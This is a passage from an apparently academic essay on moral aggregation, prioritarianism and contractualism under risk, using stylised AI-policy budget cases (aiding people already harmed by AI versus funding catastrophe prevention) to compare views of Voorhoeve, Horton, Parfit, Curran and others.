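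A harm that is minor for nearly everyone may be severe for a few. Daniel Hausman objects that Voorhoeve's view seems to condemn public health systems for treating minor ailments, a practice that meets little public opposition. Voorhoeve answers that a cold sometimes turns into a life-threatening lung infection, so treating colds in a large population prevents some severe harms. If one in 10,000 of the 50 million users missed a deadline because of the lost hour and so lost her livelihood, 5,000 people would have claims as strong as those of the 3,000. Voorhoeve adds that citizens may be willing to pay more for a system that treats minor ailments, in which case the money doesn't come from anyone with a severe one. Similarly, users might pay to have a faulty product repaired even though they would never pay to compensate a stranger for one.

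Where money really is limited, the public seems to side with Voorhoeve. In 1990, Oregon officials setting priorities for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, ranked tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective. The ranking caused public outrage.

Damage to shared institutions is harder to account for. A fake video may only briefly confuse each viewer, but courts that can no longer trust video evidence will fail some people very badly. Voorhoeve's view can count the harm to these people and the smaller loss to everyone who relies on the courts. It has more trouble with each fake's contribution, because removing one out of thousands makes no noticeable difference to anybody's claim. So here too the view gives sensible results only for a policy that covers the whole practice. One of Lu's three proposed remedies,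 a duty on companies to assess and address compounded harms, fits this need well. She recognises that such assessments tend to overlook differences between individuals, and she would combine them with individual rights over AI systems and duties of disclosure.

### Halstead on the relevance line

John Halstead, in *The Numbers Always Count* (2016), argues that the relevance line is ad hoc. Anyone can modify two conflicting theories until they give the verdicts she already wanted, he says, but the modifications need some justification apart from those verdicts. Voorhoeve replies that verdicts on cases are evidence for a principle, as observations are for a scientific theory, and that his line also has an independent basis in what people are permitted to do for themselves.

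Halstead also objects that someone with a headache has to give way to a dying person only if we compare them one against one, which a full aggregator has no reason to do. Voorhoeve admits he assumes such comparisons have some merit. He uses sympathy only to explain which departures from them are most serious. His explanation answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but it won't persuade anyone who sees no value in comparing people one at a time.

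*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* also argues against the middle position, but in favor of no aggregation at all. Its example is a googol people (10¹⁰⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe) who each wait a few extra minutes for a show to start, with nobody hurt. If that delay is a moral disaster, our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and we shouldn't trust the intuition that we should rescue Jones. If it hardly matters, small harms don't add up even when no stronger claim excludes them, and it is difficult to see why larger harms should.

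A partial aggregator could reply that her view is about whom to help, not how bad an outcome is. She would still need to explain how bad the delay is, and either answer makes her position look less stable.

### Norcross's chain

Alastair Norcross, a philosopher who defends full aggregation, argues by small steps. Suppose, as in an illustration that Voorhoeve discusses, that 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death and a billion lost fingers outweigh the 1,000 cases of paraplegia. The chain can continue through broken toes and sprains to headaches, with each harm slightly milder than the last and the numbers growing as needed. Each step compares harms that are relevant to each other, so a partial aggregator should accept every step. If outweighing is transitive, meaning that A outweighs C whenever A outweighs B and B outweighs C, then some number of headaches outweighs a death.

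Partial aggregators have to deny transitivity, either for "better than" or for what we ought to choose. Larry Temkin, who holds a partial view about which outcomes are better or worse, has to consider the possibility that "better than" is not transitive. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls this a significant bullet to bite. He thinks much less is at stake for Voorhoeve, whose view is about which option we ought to choose, and he gives an example in which even a utilitarian should choose in a circle. One of three candidates will get a prize. Judging by everyone else's happiness, A should get it ahead of B, and B ahead of C. But C would be so upset at losing to A that C should get it if the choice is only between those two. The utilitarian should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

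The utilitarian can say that "giving it to A and upsetting C" is not the same option as "giving it to A instead of B". But then a partial aggregator can likewise say that saving fingers while someone dies is not the same option as saving them when nobody's life is at stake. Tomlin's reply answers the charge of plain irrationality. The chain remains somewhat uncomfortable, though, because a planner who exchanged one programme for another at each link would end up treating headaches after making only exchanges she approves of.

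### Options nobody will choose

Norcross, Parfit and Halstead object that the view makes a decision depend on options that nobody will take. Suppose a rescuer can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. On this view, she should save the fingers. But if she could also choose to save one person from dying, the fingers would become irrelevant and she should prevent the thousand cases of paraplegia, which outweigh the death. So she has a reason to find out whether she can save the dying person, although she won't save him either way. Respecting his claim also seems to require her to save other people from a different harm.

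Voorhoeve answers with a case about a promise. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker. This would be generous but is not a duty, and you decide you would rather live alone. Then an old friend, whom you once promised to put up, asks to stay. You may not refuse him just to protect your privacy, but you may refuse because you have given the room to the asylum seeker, which now seems the best thing to do. The promise rules out living alone even though you don't keep it. If you couldn't remember whether your friend had written to ask, you ought to check.

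The case shows that this pattern of choice can be reasonable, but it is less clear whether the dying person's claim works like the promise. Your friend can at least see why his request left you no right to an empty room, whereas the billion people lose their fingers because of a claim that the rescuer also leaves unmet.

### Mixed groups and Tadros's localised version

Real AI programmes help people with injuries of differing severity, and Tomlin thinks this causes worse trouble. Voorhoeve's third step could mean that a claim is relevant only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest opposing claim, or to the strongest claim on either side. Suppose that severe impairment is relevant to death and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. Suppose also that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh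 one severe impairment.

If ten people who face severe impairment should take priority over one dying person, adding ten people who face mild impairment to each group could reverse a close decision. The opposing-side reading counts only the additions on the dying person's side, because their strongest opponents face severe impairment rather than death. The equal additions therefore strengthen only the dying person's side.

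The either-side reading avoids that result, but it can make a group lose because someone with the strongest claim of all joins it. Two hundred people who face mild impairment outweigh fifteen who face severe impairment. If one dying person joins the two hundred, their claims all become irrelevant next to his, and the fifteen outweigh his claim alone.

Victor Tadros's localised version of partial aggregation (2019) deals with this by judging relevance one pair of claims at a time. A mild impairment has no force against a death, but it does have force against a severe impairment in the same group. So the two hundred still outweigh the fifteen after the dying person joins the fifteen, and in the earlier case the two sets of ten mild claims can cancel out. However, someone must decide which claims to set against which, and the answer can depend on that choice. *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*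 argues that neither local nor global relevance can match our intuitions about tie-breaks without giving up other intuitions, and proposes a hybrid.

### Horton's combined choices

*Always Aggregate* (Horton 2018) centres on the pairing problem and is probably the most serious attack on partial aggregation. *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2025) restates the problem with four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Each is as bad as two of the next on the list, and harms are relevant to each other if they are no more than two places apart. Group A is one person facing death, B is five people facing a lost limb, C is a hundred facing paraplegia, and D is a thousand facing a lost finger.

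| Choice | Group to save | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | Four lost limbs match a death |
| C or D | D | 400 lost fingers match C |
| A or D | A | Fingers are irrelevant to death |
| C or B | C | C's claims are stronger and more numerous |

Now suppose the rescuer must choose between saving A and C together and saving B and D together. When the choice was between A and D alone, she chose A. Adding C and B puts a hundred more cases of paraplegia on A's side and only five lost limbs on D's, so if she now saves B and D, she has switched to D's side even though A's side gained more. If she saves A and C, she goes against her separate choices of B over A and D over C.

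Hart thinks the first result is devastating but that partial aggregators can accept the second. They must accept something similar anyway, because A beats D and C beats B, so whichever combination the rescuer chooses, some way of splitting up the choice will give the opposite answer. He explains the change by an interaction between the claims, just as a football team with the better player in every position can lose to one whose players combine well. His rule is to match each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The hundred cases of paraplegia then cancel the five lost limbs, which leaves nothing relevant to set against the death, so the fingers don't count and the rescuer should choose A and C.

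Horton answers this kind of reply with a case in which two buttons on the left save A or B, and two on the right save C or D. If your arms are slightly too short to reach both pairs at once, you should press B and then D. With longer arms you could press A and C together, and it seems absurd for lives to depend on arm span. Hart replies that the two choices are independent here, so they should get separate answers however long your arms are. The combined case arises only if pressing B disables C and pressing D disables A. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) defends partial aggregation against a different argument of Horton's, which uses cases with risk and several decisions. Wu argues that the same problem arises without risk, and that partial aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about sequences of choices, which he rejects.

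Rüger proposes a more modest view. If someone has a much stronger claim than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, we should help her. Otherwise we should bring about the best outcome, which may be the one with the largest total. This view ranks the 3,000 livelihoods above the 50 million hours. But in Hart's combined case, five lost limbs are close enough to a death that the priority for much stronger claims no longer applies. The total would then seem to favour B and D, a result Hart finds devastating.

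Hart's own solution is coherent, but it creates a problem for public spending on AI harms. A regulator with two separate budgets would help B and D, while a legislature that had to vote for one of two packages would help A and C. The people and their injuries are the same in both cases, so who gets help depends on whether the choices are made separately or as packages. With full aggregation this makes no difference, and Horton concludes that we should always aggregate, which means leaving Jones in pain if enough people are watching the match.

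## Priority to the worse off, with and without risk

Horton's conclusion that we should always aggregate leaves open how much each person's gain should count. A planner can still add up gains across people while giving extra weight to gains for the badly off, a view called prioritarianism. This view seems to favour Remedy, whose 3,000 beneficiaries start at 25, while nearly everyone Safeguard protects is at 100. But when outcomes are uncertain, prioritarians have to decide at what point to apply the extra weight, and the two main answers rank the programmes in opposite orders.

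### Nagel's two children

Derek Parfit made prioritarianism prominent with a lecture in 1991. He discussed a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. If the family moves to the city, the ill child can get treatment. If it moves to a suburb, the healthy child will have a better life, and will gain more than the ill child would from the city. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) puts the choice in numbers, but warns that they suggest a precision that does not exist even in principle.

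| | Healthy child | Ill child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian would move to the suburb. Nagel calls the move to the city an egalitarian decision, but Parfit offers a different reason for it, that the ill child's smaller gain may matter more simply because that child is worse off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) turns this idea into a formula. If an outcome x gives N people the well-being levels w₁ to w_N, its value is

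V(x) = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Because g is increasing, a gain to anyone makes the outcome better. Because it is concave, each further unit of well-being adds less than the one before. With the square root, for example, raising someone from 25 to 36 adds 1 to the sum. Someone at 81 would have to rise to 100 to add as much, so 19 units for her count the same as 11 units for the person at 25.

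Prioritarians have to say how much priority the worse off get, because different choices of g can give different answers in Nagel's case. The square root gives 7.63 for the city and 8 for the suburb, so it favours the ill child too weakly to change the utilitarian answer. A more sharply curved function, g(w) = −1/w, gives −0.150 for the city and −0.151 for the suburb, which puts the city narrowly ahead.

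### Equality and sufficiency

Prioritarians need not think that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit compares low well-being to high altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On his view, a benefit to someone at a well-being level of 25 has extra weight because 25 is low, whatever level other people have reached. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that an outcome improves in one respect when the better off lose and nobody gains. Parfit calls the objection to this implication the Levelling Down Objection, and prioritarians avoid it.

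The two views also differ over people whom a choice doesn't affect. Suppose a policy would raise Able's well-being from 50 to 54 and lower Baker's from 100 to 90, without affecting Rick. One rule sensitive to relative position multiplies the lowest of the three levels by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. A prioritarian's verdict on the policy doesn't depend on Rick's level. Still, any prioritarian ranking of outcomes can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so an egalitarian and a prioritarian may agree on every ranking and differ only in their reasons.

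Unlike ordinary prioritarianism, sufficiency views set a threshold for a good enough life and give gains below it absolute priority over gains above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version, based on work by Roger Crisp, in which gains above the threshold add up as they do under utilitarianism. The usual objection is that a tiny gain for one person just below the threshold outweighs large gains for any number of people just above it.

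### The sum remains

Prioritarianism changes the weights but still adds across people, so it doesn't satisfy partial aggregators. In the earlier choice between saving 3,000 livelihoods and saving 50 million users an hour each, a planner who counted unweighted losses needed 36 million users to match the workers. If each worker's well-being would fall from 49 to 25 and the users are at 100, taking square roots makes each worker's loss count for 2 and each user's for 0.0001, so it now takes 60 million users. A prioritarian planner therefore saves the livelihoods when there are 50 million users but would abandon them for 70 million. Similarly, Jones's pain in the transmitter room counts for more if he is badly off, but a large enough audience still outweighs it.

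Some prioritarians reply that a weighted sum already respects individuals. Matthew Adler gives each person a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for her, and the claim is stronger the more she would gain and the lower her starting point. The better outcome is the one supported by the stronger claims. Thomas Porter similarly argues, in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012), that priority is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. This answers the charge that the view ignores who gains and who loses. It won't satisfy Taurek or a strict contractualist, who object to combining claims however they are weighted.

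### Applying priority before or after the outcome

A planner can bring priority to a risky choice in two main ways. Under ex ante priority, she works out each person's expected well-being, applies g to it, and adds the results:

V = g(E[w₁]) + g(E[w₂]) + … + g(E[w_N])

Under ex post priority, she applies g to each person's level in every possible outcome, adds across people, and then takes the probability-weighted average:

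V = E[g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)]

Adler recommends the ex post formula for public policy, as Voorhoeve explains in a review of Adler's book. David McCarthy instead defines prioritarianism by axioms for ranking lotteries, so risk is part of the view from the beginning.

Where nothing is uncertain, the two formulas agree. Remedy is certain to raise 3,000 people from 25 to 49, so with the square root its score on both is 3,000 × (7 − 5) = 6,000. Safeguard's score depends on the formula:

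- Ex ante, each of 8 billion people rises from an expected 99.99999 to 100. The square root rises by about 0.0000005, which gives a total of about 4,000.
- Ex post, there is a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing 8 billion falls from 100 to 0. Each fall counts for 10, which gives a total of 8,000.

| Rule | Remedy | Safeguard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted expected value | 72,000 | 80,000 | Safeguard, by 11% |
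| Ex ante priority | 6,000 | 4,000 | Remedy, by 50% |
| Ex post priority | 6,000 | 8,000 | Safeguard, by 33% |

The difference comes from the weight given to each unit of well-being. A unit for Remedy's beneficiaries counts for 0.083 on average. Before the outcome is known, almost everyone Safeguard protects is at the top of the scale, where a unit counts for only 0.05. But a catastrophe would drop all of them to the bottom, and a unit counts for 0.1 on average over that whole fall. Ex post priority therefore favours Safeguard more strongly than unweighted expected value does, even though Remedy helps the people AI has already harmed.

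Nils Holtug offers prioritarians a way to avoid both formulas. He ranks choices by the outcomes they will actually have, so Safeguard is better only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. On this view, Remedy is almost certainly better. But a planner doesn't know whether the catastrophe would happen, and Holtug agrees that she needs a separate procedure for deciding. That procedure may turn out to be ex post priority.

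### The curve and the level of the dead

The square root is only one possible curve. The table gives scores for some others, and the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Function g(w) | Remedy | Safeguard, ex ante | Safeguard, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (no priority) | 72,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| w to the power 0.8 | 28,098 | 25,479 | 31,849 |
| Square root of w | 6,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
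| Fourth root of w | 1,229 | 632 | 2,530 |
| Logarithm of w | 2,019 | 800 | Infinite |

Even mild priority moves the ex ante verdict to Remedy, and the gap between the two forms widens as the curve bends more sharply. The last row shows a serious problem for the ex post form. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of a death, however small, outweighs any benefit to the living. The function −1/w, under which treating the ill child ranked higher in Nagel's case, has the same defect. A prioritarian who wants that much priority and uses the ex post formula can't put death at zero.

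There are independent reasons not to put it there. Prioritarians usually apply g to well-being over a whole life, and someone killed at 40 may already have had half of a very good one. Her lifetime level would then be about 50, twice that of Remedy's 3,000 people. If everyone killed in the catastrophe ended at 50, and its probability were doubled to keep Safeguard's unweighted total at 80,000, Safeguard would score only 4,686 under ex post priority and Remedy would rank higher.

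If those who die end at level L, each unit they lose counts on average for 1/(10 + √L), compared with 1/12 for each unit that Remedy provides. So, with the square root, ex post priority helps Safeguard only if L is below 4. If well-being builds up evenly over an 80-year life, only children who die before about age three would be that badly off. The argument that the dead are the worst off therefore depends heavily on the stipulation that death counts as 0.

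A planner could defend the stipulation by looking only at how well each life will go from now on, so that death counts as 0. But she would then have to measure Remedy's beneficiaries the same way, and an old person with a few pleasant years left would count as badly off no matter how good their life had been.

A threshold can also reverse the result. Suppose a sufficiency view counts well-being only up to 50 in its first comparison, applies the square root below that threshold, and takes the expected score. Remedy then scores higher than Safeguard, 6,000 to 5,657, because half of the well-being the catastrophe's victims would lose is above the threshold, while everything Remedy provides is below it.

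### Prospects that are worse for everyone

The best-known objection to ex post priority is in Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). In the encyclopedia's version, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and doctors must treat her before anyone knows which.

| Treatment | If severe | If slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
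|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

Anandi can expect to do better with the treatment for the slight impairment, and the choice affects nobody else, but ex post priority with the square root still recommends the other treatment. Agmon and Hitchens (2019) summarise the objection in *Prioritarianism* by saying that someone who chooses between another person's possible futures is allowed to reason prudentially on her behalf.

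Otsuka and Voorhoeve then compare Anandi with two people. Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and treatment would help each of them as much as it would help Anandi if she had the same impairment. Ex post priority gives these benefits the same relative weight as in Anandi's case. But Bernard can tell Chimwala that he is worse off than she is, whereas Anandi's possible futures have no competing claims on each other. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarianism fails to account for the separateness of persons, which its defenders say it takes seriously.

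The objection matters a lot for catastrophic risk, because a threat to everyone resembles a threat to one person. Suppose the fund could either pay for Safeguard or spare each of the 8 billion people a 27-second delay. If an hour is worth 0.002 units, as before, 27 seconds are worth 0.000015 units to each person, compared with 0.00001 for Safeguard, so preventing the delay gives everyone higher expected well-being. Under ex post priority, however, preventing the delay scores 6,000 and Safeguard scores 8,000, so the planner would choose the option that is worse for everyone in expectation. She can't appeal to fairness either, since in every possible outcome all the people in the example fare the same.

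Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, argues that the view can recommend an act that lowers the total, increases inequality and worsens everyone's prospects. Suppose two people face an even chance of both living at 100 or both dying at 0, so each can expect 50. A second option would leave one at 36 and the other at 25 for certain. That is worse for both beforehand, lowers the expected total from 100 to 61, and creates an inequality that the gamble could not. But if we value each person's well-being at its square root, the certain option scores 11 and the gamble only 10.

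Prioritarians have several replies. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts the conflict, holding that the extra weight belongs in moral evaluation but not in a person's evaluation of her own prospects, so the two can properly diverge. Porter thinks Otsuka and Voorhoeve may be right that priority disregards the unity of a single life, but he denies that this counts straightforwardly against a view about justice between people. Andrew Williams suggests restricting priority to conflicts between people. That resolves Anandi and the 27 seconds but not the budget case, where the interests of Remedy's 3,000 do conflict with everyone else's. Parfit moved to a hybrid that includes both the ex ante and the ex post forms, so he still has to say how much each should count.

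A more radical reply is to question how the objection measures prospects. The objection assumes that how good a prospect is for a person depends only on her expected well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bernoulli. But someone might reasonably care more about avoiding a loss of 50 units than about gaining 50. If the right measure of her prospects is the expected value of g(w), with the same g that the prioritarian uses, then ex post priority never goes against what is better for everyone. Each of the 8 billion would then prefer Safeguard to the 27 seconds, and the utilitarian, not the prioritarian, would override them. This reply requires the same function to measure both how cautious people should be for themselves and how much a planner should favour the worse off. A version of Harsanyi's theorem without Bernoulli gives some reason to accept that, though the two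 ideas seem quite different.

### Known victims

Ex ante priority always favours an option that is better for everyone beforehand, but its verdicts can change in ways that a planner can predict. The pollutant discussed earlier gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-ten-million risk of death. Removing it scores 4,000, so a planner would choose Remedy instead. Suppose a test then identifies the people whom the pollutant will kill while there is still time to save them. Each of them faces a certain fall from 100 to 0, and saving about 800 people scores about 8,000, so the planner switches from Remedy to saving them. She could have predicted this, because the test was almost certain to find at least 700 victims, and 600 would have been enough to match Remedy.

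Some philosophers defend part of this pattern. They think we should save identified people even at the expense of a somewhat larger number of statistical people, who will be harmed but whom nobody can name yet. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, justifies this by saying that the moral value of a survival chance decreases as the chance grows, so an extra chance matters most to someone who has almost none. That supports helping the 800 once we know who they are. It is harder to see why a planner should give their deaths less weight beforehand, when she knows that the deaths will occur but not whose they will be.

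A related problem arises even where nobody dies. Suppose a planner can either give Carlie and Dave 49 each or toss a coin that will leave one of them at 80 and the other at 20. Ex ante priority favours the toss, because it gives each of them an expected 50. But either outcome of the toss scores 13.42, the sum of the square roots of 80 and 20, compared with 14 for two people at 49. The planner chooses the toss although she knows she will think its result worse than the alternative.

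If she can still switch after the toss, she will, and both people end up with 49. Each person's prospects before the toss would have been better if she were going to let the result stand. So a planner who applies ex ante priority at each step can also worsen everyone's prospects, which was the objection to the ex post form. She could commit to her original plan, but then she would knowingly refuse help to whoever ended up at 20, for the sake of prospects that no longer exist. It isn't obvious why prospects before the toss should decide what she does after it.

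A person's prospects can also depend on how she is described. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of choosing what gives everyone better prospects is incomplete as philosophers usually state it. In the pollutant case, a planner thinks before the test that Maria has a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. The planner also knows that the oldest victim will certainly die, and Maria may be the oldest victim. If she is, she has very different prospects under the two descriptions, and ex ante priority gives different weights to helping her depending on which description the planner uses.

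### Evaluating the whole distribution

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a third rule that avoids some of these problems. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as that outcome's distribution. With the square root, 80 for Carlie and 20 for Dave is as good as 45 each. The planner then chooses the option with the highest expected equivalent.

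In a catastrophe everyone is at 0, and otherwise the equivalent is slightly under 100. Safeguard therefore raises the expected equivalent by 0.00001, the same as each person's gain in expected well-being. Remedy raises it by 0.000015, so the rule ranks Remedy higher. The planner also prefers sparing everyone the 27-second delay to funding Safeguard. When everyone is in the same position, the rule follows their shared prospects, and Adler has expressed sympathy for it in such cases. The rule is the opposite of catastrophe aversion, because it treats the pollutant as twice as bad as an AI catastrophe with the same expected deaths. It does so because the pollutant leaves a few people much worse off than the rest, while a catastrophe that kills everyone creates no such inequality.

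| Rule | Respects what is better for everyone beforehand | Respects what is better in every outcome | Ignores unaffected people | Budget case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante priority | Yes | No | Yes | Remedy |
| Ex post priority | No | Yes | Yes | Safeguard |
| Expected equivalent | Only if everyone is in the same position | Yes | No | Remedy |

A drawback of Fleurbaey's rule is that a decision may depend on people it cannot affect. Suppose the planner includes 100 billion people who lived in the past, all at 25. Safeguard then beats Remedy by about a quarter, although neither programme affects those people. Parfit thought that research on ancient Egypt could not be relevant to whether we should have children, and it seems equally irrelevant to AI safety budgets.

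No prioritarian rule could have a yes in both of the first two columns. The Carlie and Dave case shows that anyone who thinks a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person improves an outcome will sometimes have to choose between the option that gives everyone better prospects and the option that is better however things turn out. Utilitarians avoid this conflict only because they don't think the transfer improves the outcome.

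### Who is worse off when future people count

Greaves and MacAskill think that priority to the worse off leaves their case for the far future intact. Risk aversion generally strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes, and they say that similar remarks apply to ex post prioritarianism. Their claim holds in the budget case if the dead count as 0, because the size of the future then matters far more than the curve. If 10¹⁴ future lives at 100 depend on Safeguard, and never living also counts as 0, the value of those lives is about 14,000 times Remedy's without priority weighting and about 17,000 times with ex post priority.

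The same holds for an AI takeover that people survive. Suppose 10¹⁴ people would live at a well-being level of 16 under a machine's rule and at 100 otherwise, and Safeguard removes a one-in-ten-million chance of the bad future. Safeguard's benefit to them is worth about 11,700 times as much as Remedy's without priority, and 10,000 times as much with the square root. The people in the bad future would be worse off than Remedy's beneficiaries are now, so priority gives no reason to neglect them. Priority would weaken their claims only if they were going to be well off even without Safeguard.

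Extinction raises a harder question, since a prioritarian must assign a welfare level to people who might never exist. If that level is 0, ex ante priority gives absurd results. Suppose 10²⁰ possible people each have a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 10¹⁴ who will live. Each can expect only 0.0001 units, which makes them by far the worst off people in the calculation. The square root gives the future an ex ante score of 10¹⁸, a thousand times its ex post score of 10¹⁵. Adding more possible people would raise the ex ante score even if no more of them would live.

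Many philosophers deny that someone who never exists has any level of well-being. One alternative is to consider a person's expected well-being given that she exists. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey combine this measure with her final well-being in an egalitarian view. On the first measure alone, Safeguard does nothing for future people if it changes only whether they will live. The same 10¹⁴ lives can therefore outweigh every other consideration or count for nothing, depending on a choice about non-existence that the idea of priority does not settle.

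Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws attention to lives that are not worth living. If g is concave and g(0) = 0, a life at −50 makes the world worse by more than a life at 50 makes it better. With g(w) = √(100 + w) − 10, for example, the good life adds 2.25 and the bad one subtracts 2.93, so it takes about 1.3 good lives to make up for each bad one. A prioritarian will therefore be more pessimistic than a total utilitarian about whether humanity's survival is good, which could reduce the value of preventing extinction even if everyone agrees on the odds.

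Prioritarians who add up the value of lives also face the objection that their view can favor a large, impoverished population over a smaller, well-off one. If the value of a life is the square root of its well-being, ten billion people at 100 score 100 billion, while 200 billion people at 1 score 200 billion, even though their total well-being is only a fifth as large. Dividing by the number of people avoids this result, but it makes the value of new lives depend on how well everyone else has lived. Another remedy is to count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some positive level, and as a loss if it is below, but then adding people whose lives are just worth living makes things worse.

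Mogensen examines the argument that, because each new generation brings new inequalities, things would be best in respect of equality if no more people were born. The argument assumes that inequalities add up as the population grows and that equal relations between people have no positive value to offset them. He finds both assumptions credible if equality matters in itself. Prioritarians avoid this awkward implication because they don't regard inequality as bad in itself. O’Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, discusses another case, discovered by Otsuka, in which prioritarianism gives the intuitive verdict about possible people and egalitarianism seems unable to.

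The best-off beings in the future may be AIs. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, imagines digital minds so efficient that the resources for one happy human could support ten of them, each with 100 times her well-being. Replacing the human would multiply total well-being by 1,000. Summing the square roots of individuals' well-being instead would reduce that multiple to 100, so a prioritarian would still approve of replacing everyone. Giving extra weight to the worse off protects humans when they compete with such minds for a given benefit, but it does nothing to keep humans in existence. Hong proposes extending priority from individuals to groups.

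Parfit at one point held that the priority view cannot apply where different people would exist in the different outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. This restriction, which Otsuka and Shlomi Segall both criticise, spares prioritarians from having to assign a level of well-being to the unborn. But it also means that a prioritarian can't use her formula to say how much extinction matters beyond the deaths of people now alive. Her case for preventing extinction would have to rest on the interests of those 8 billion people, or on a further principle about future generations that she has yet to supply.

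## Small chances of catastrophe and the claims of individuals

If the case for preventing extinction rests on the interests of the 8 billion people now alive, it matters how much each of them has at stake. In the budget case, Safeguard gives each person an expected benefit of 0.00001 units, while Remedy gives each person it helps 24 units, 2.4 million times as much. A planner who adds up claims can accept that gap, because 8 billion tiny gains make a large total. A contractualist compares people one at a time, so the gap seems decisive to her. A partial aggregator must decide whether a claim to 0.00001 units is relevant to a claim to 24. But it isn't obvious that someone who might die has such a tiny claim, since she would lose 100 units if she died, about four times what each of Remedy's beneficiaries stands to gain.

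### Ex ante and ex post contractualism

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two ways contractualists discount complaints for risk. An ex ante complaint belongs to a particular person and equals the difference a policy makes to her expected well-being. An ex post complaint belongs to whoever ends up in a certain position, such as the person who would die without treatment. It equals that person's whole loss multiplied by the change the policy makes to the probability of that loss.

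In Curran's example, a million people are at risk of a fatal disease, and exactly one of them, nobody knows who, will die if nobody gets treatment. A pill would remove the risk but cause nausea, which is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, all million people therefore have a complaint against giving the pill, and nobody has one against withholding it. Ex post, withholding the pill leads to one person's death, and that person's complaint outweighs any single complaint about nausea.

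Johann Frick defends the ex ante version with the example of mass vaccination. Suppose a vaccine spares each of a million people a week of illness but gives each of them an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Everyone may reasonably want it. An ex post contractualist, however, would have to compare a 63% chance that somebody dies with one person's week of illness, and would probably withhold the vaccine.

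On Frick's version, people who will die but whom nobody can identify have very weak claims, so saving one identified person would take priority over removing the pollutant that will kill about 800 of the world's 8 billion people. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks the ex ante view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and he recommends an ex post approach. That approach gives a good reason to remove the pollutant, but it may not strengthen the case for Safeguard.

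### Curran's argument

In Curran's main case, Chancy Treatment, each of 100 million people has a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and an inexpensive pill would reduce that risk to zero. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is 99.999% certain to cure him. There is enough money for the pills or for Arthur's treatment, but not both. The pills would save 5,000 lives in expectation.

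Ex ante, Arthur's complaint about almost certain death outweighs any one person's complaint about a 1-in-20,000 risk, so a contractualist treats Arthur. Ex post, if the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pills, so a contractualist who thinks we should save the greater number can choose the pills.

In the Dependent version of the case, either all 100 million people develop the disease or none do. The pills still save 5,000 lives in expectation, but there is no possible outcome in which exactly 5,000 people die. Ex post there are 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.995%. These are no stronger than the ex ante complaints, so Arthur's complaint is the strongest on both measures.

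The pollutant and the AI catastrophe differ in the same way. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, ranks the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, then asks how likely the person at each rank is to be harmed.

| Person | Risk of death from the pollutant | Risk of death from the AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Any named person | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
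| The worst off, whoever that is | Almost 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| The 700th worst off | Almost 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| The 800th worst off | About 0.5 | 1 in 10 million |
| The 900th worst off | Less than 0.001 | 1 in 10 million |

Each threat carries 800 expected deaths in total across the 8 billion ranks. The pollutant concentrates the risk on about 800 ranks, while the catastrophe spreads it evenly over all of them. So an ex post contractualist would remove the pollutant before paying for Remedy, because a near-certain loss of 100 units outweighs a loss of 24. She would still choose Remedy over Safeguard, as an ex ante contractualist would.

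The argument so far concerns comparing people one by one. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) extends it to partial aggregation with an example about AI. A philanthropist can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI security research that would lower a country's risk of an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation.

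1. A complaint is only as strong as the difference the choice makes to one person, discounted for risk.
2. Complaints can be added together only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side.
3. The research changes each person's risk of death by five in ten million, so each ex ante complaint is very weak.
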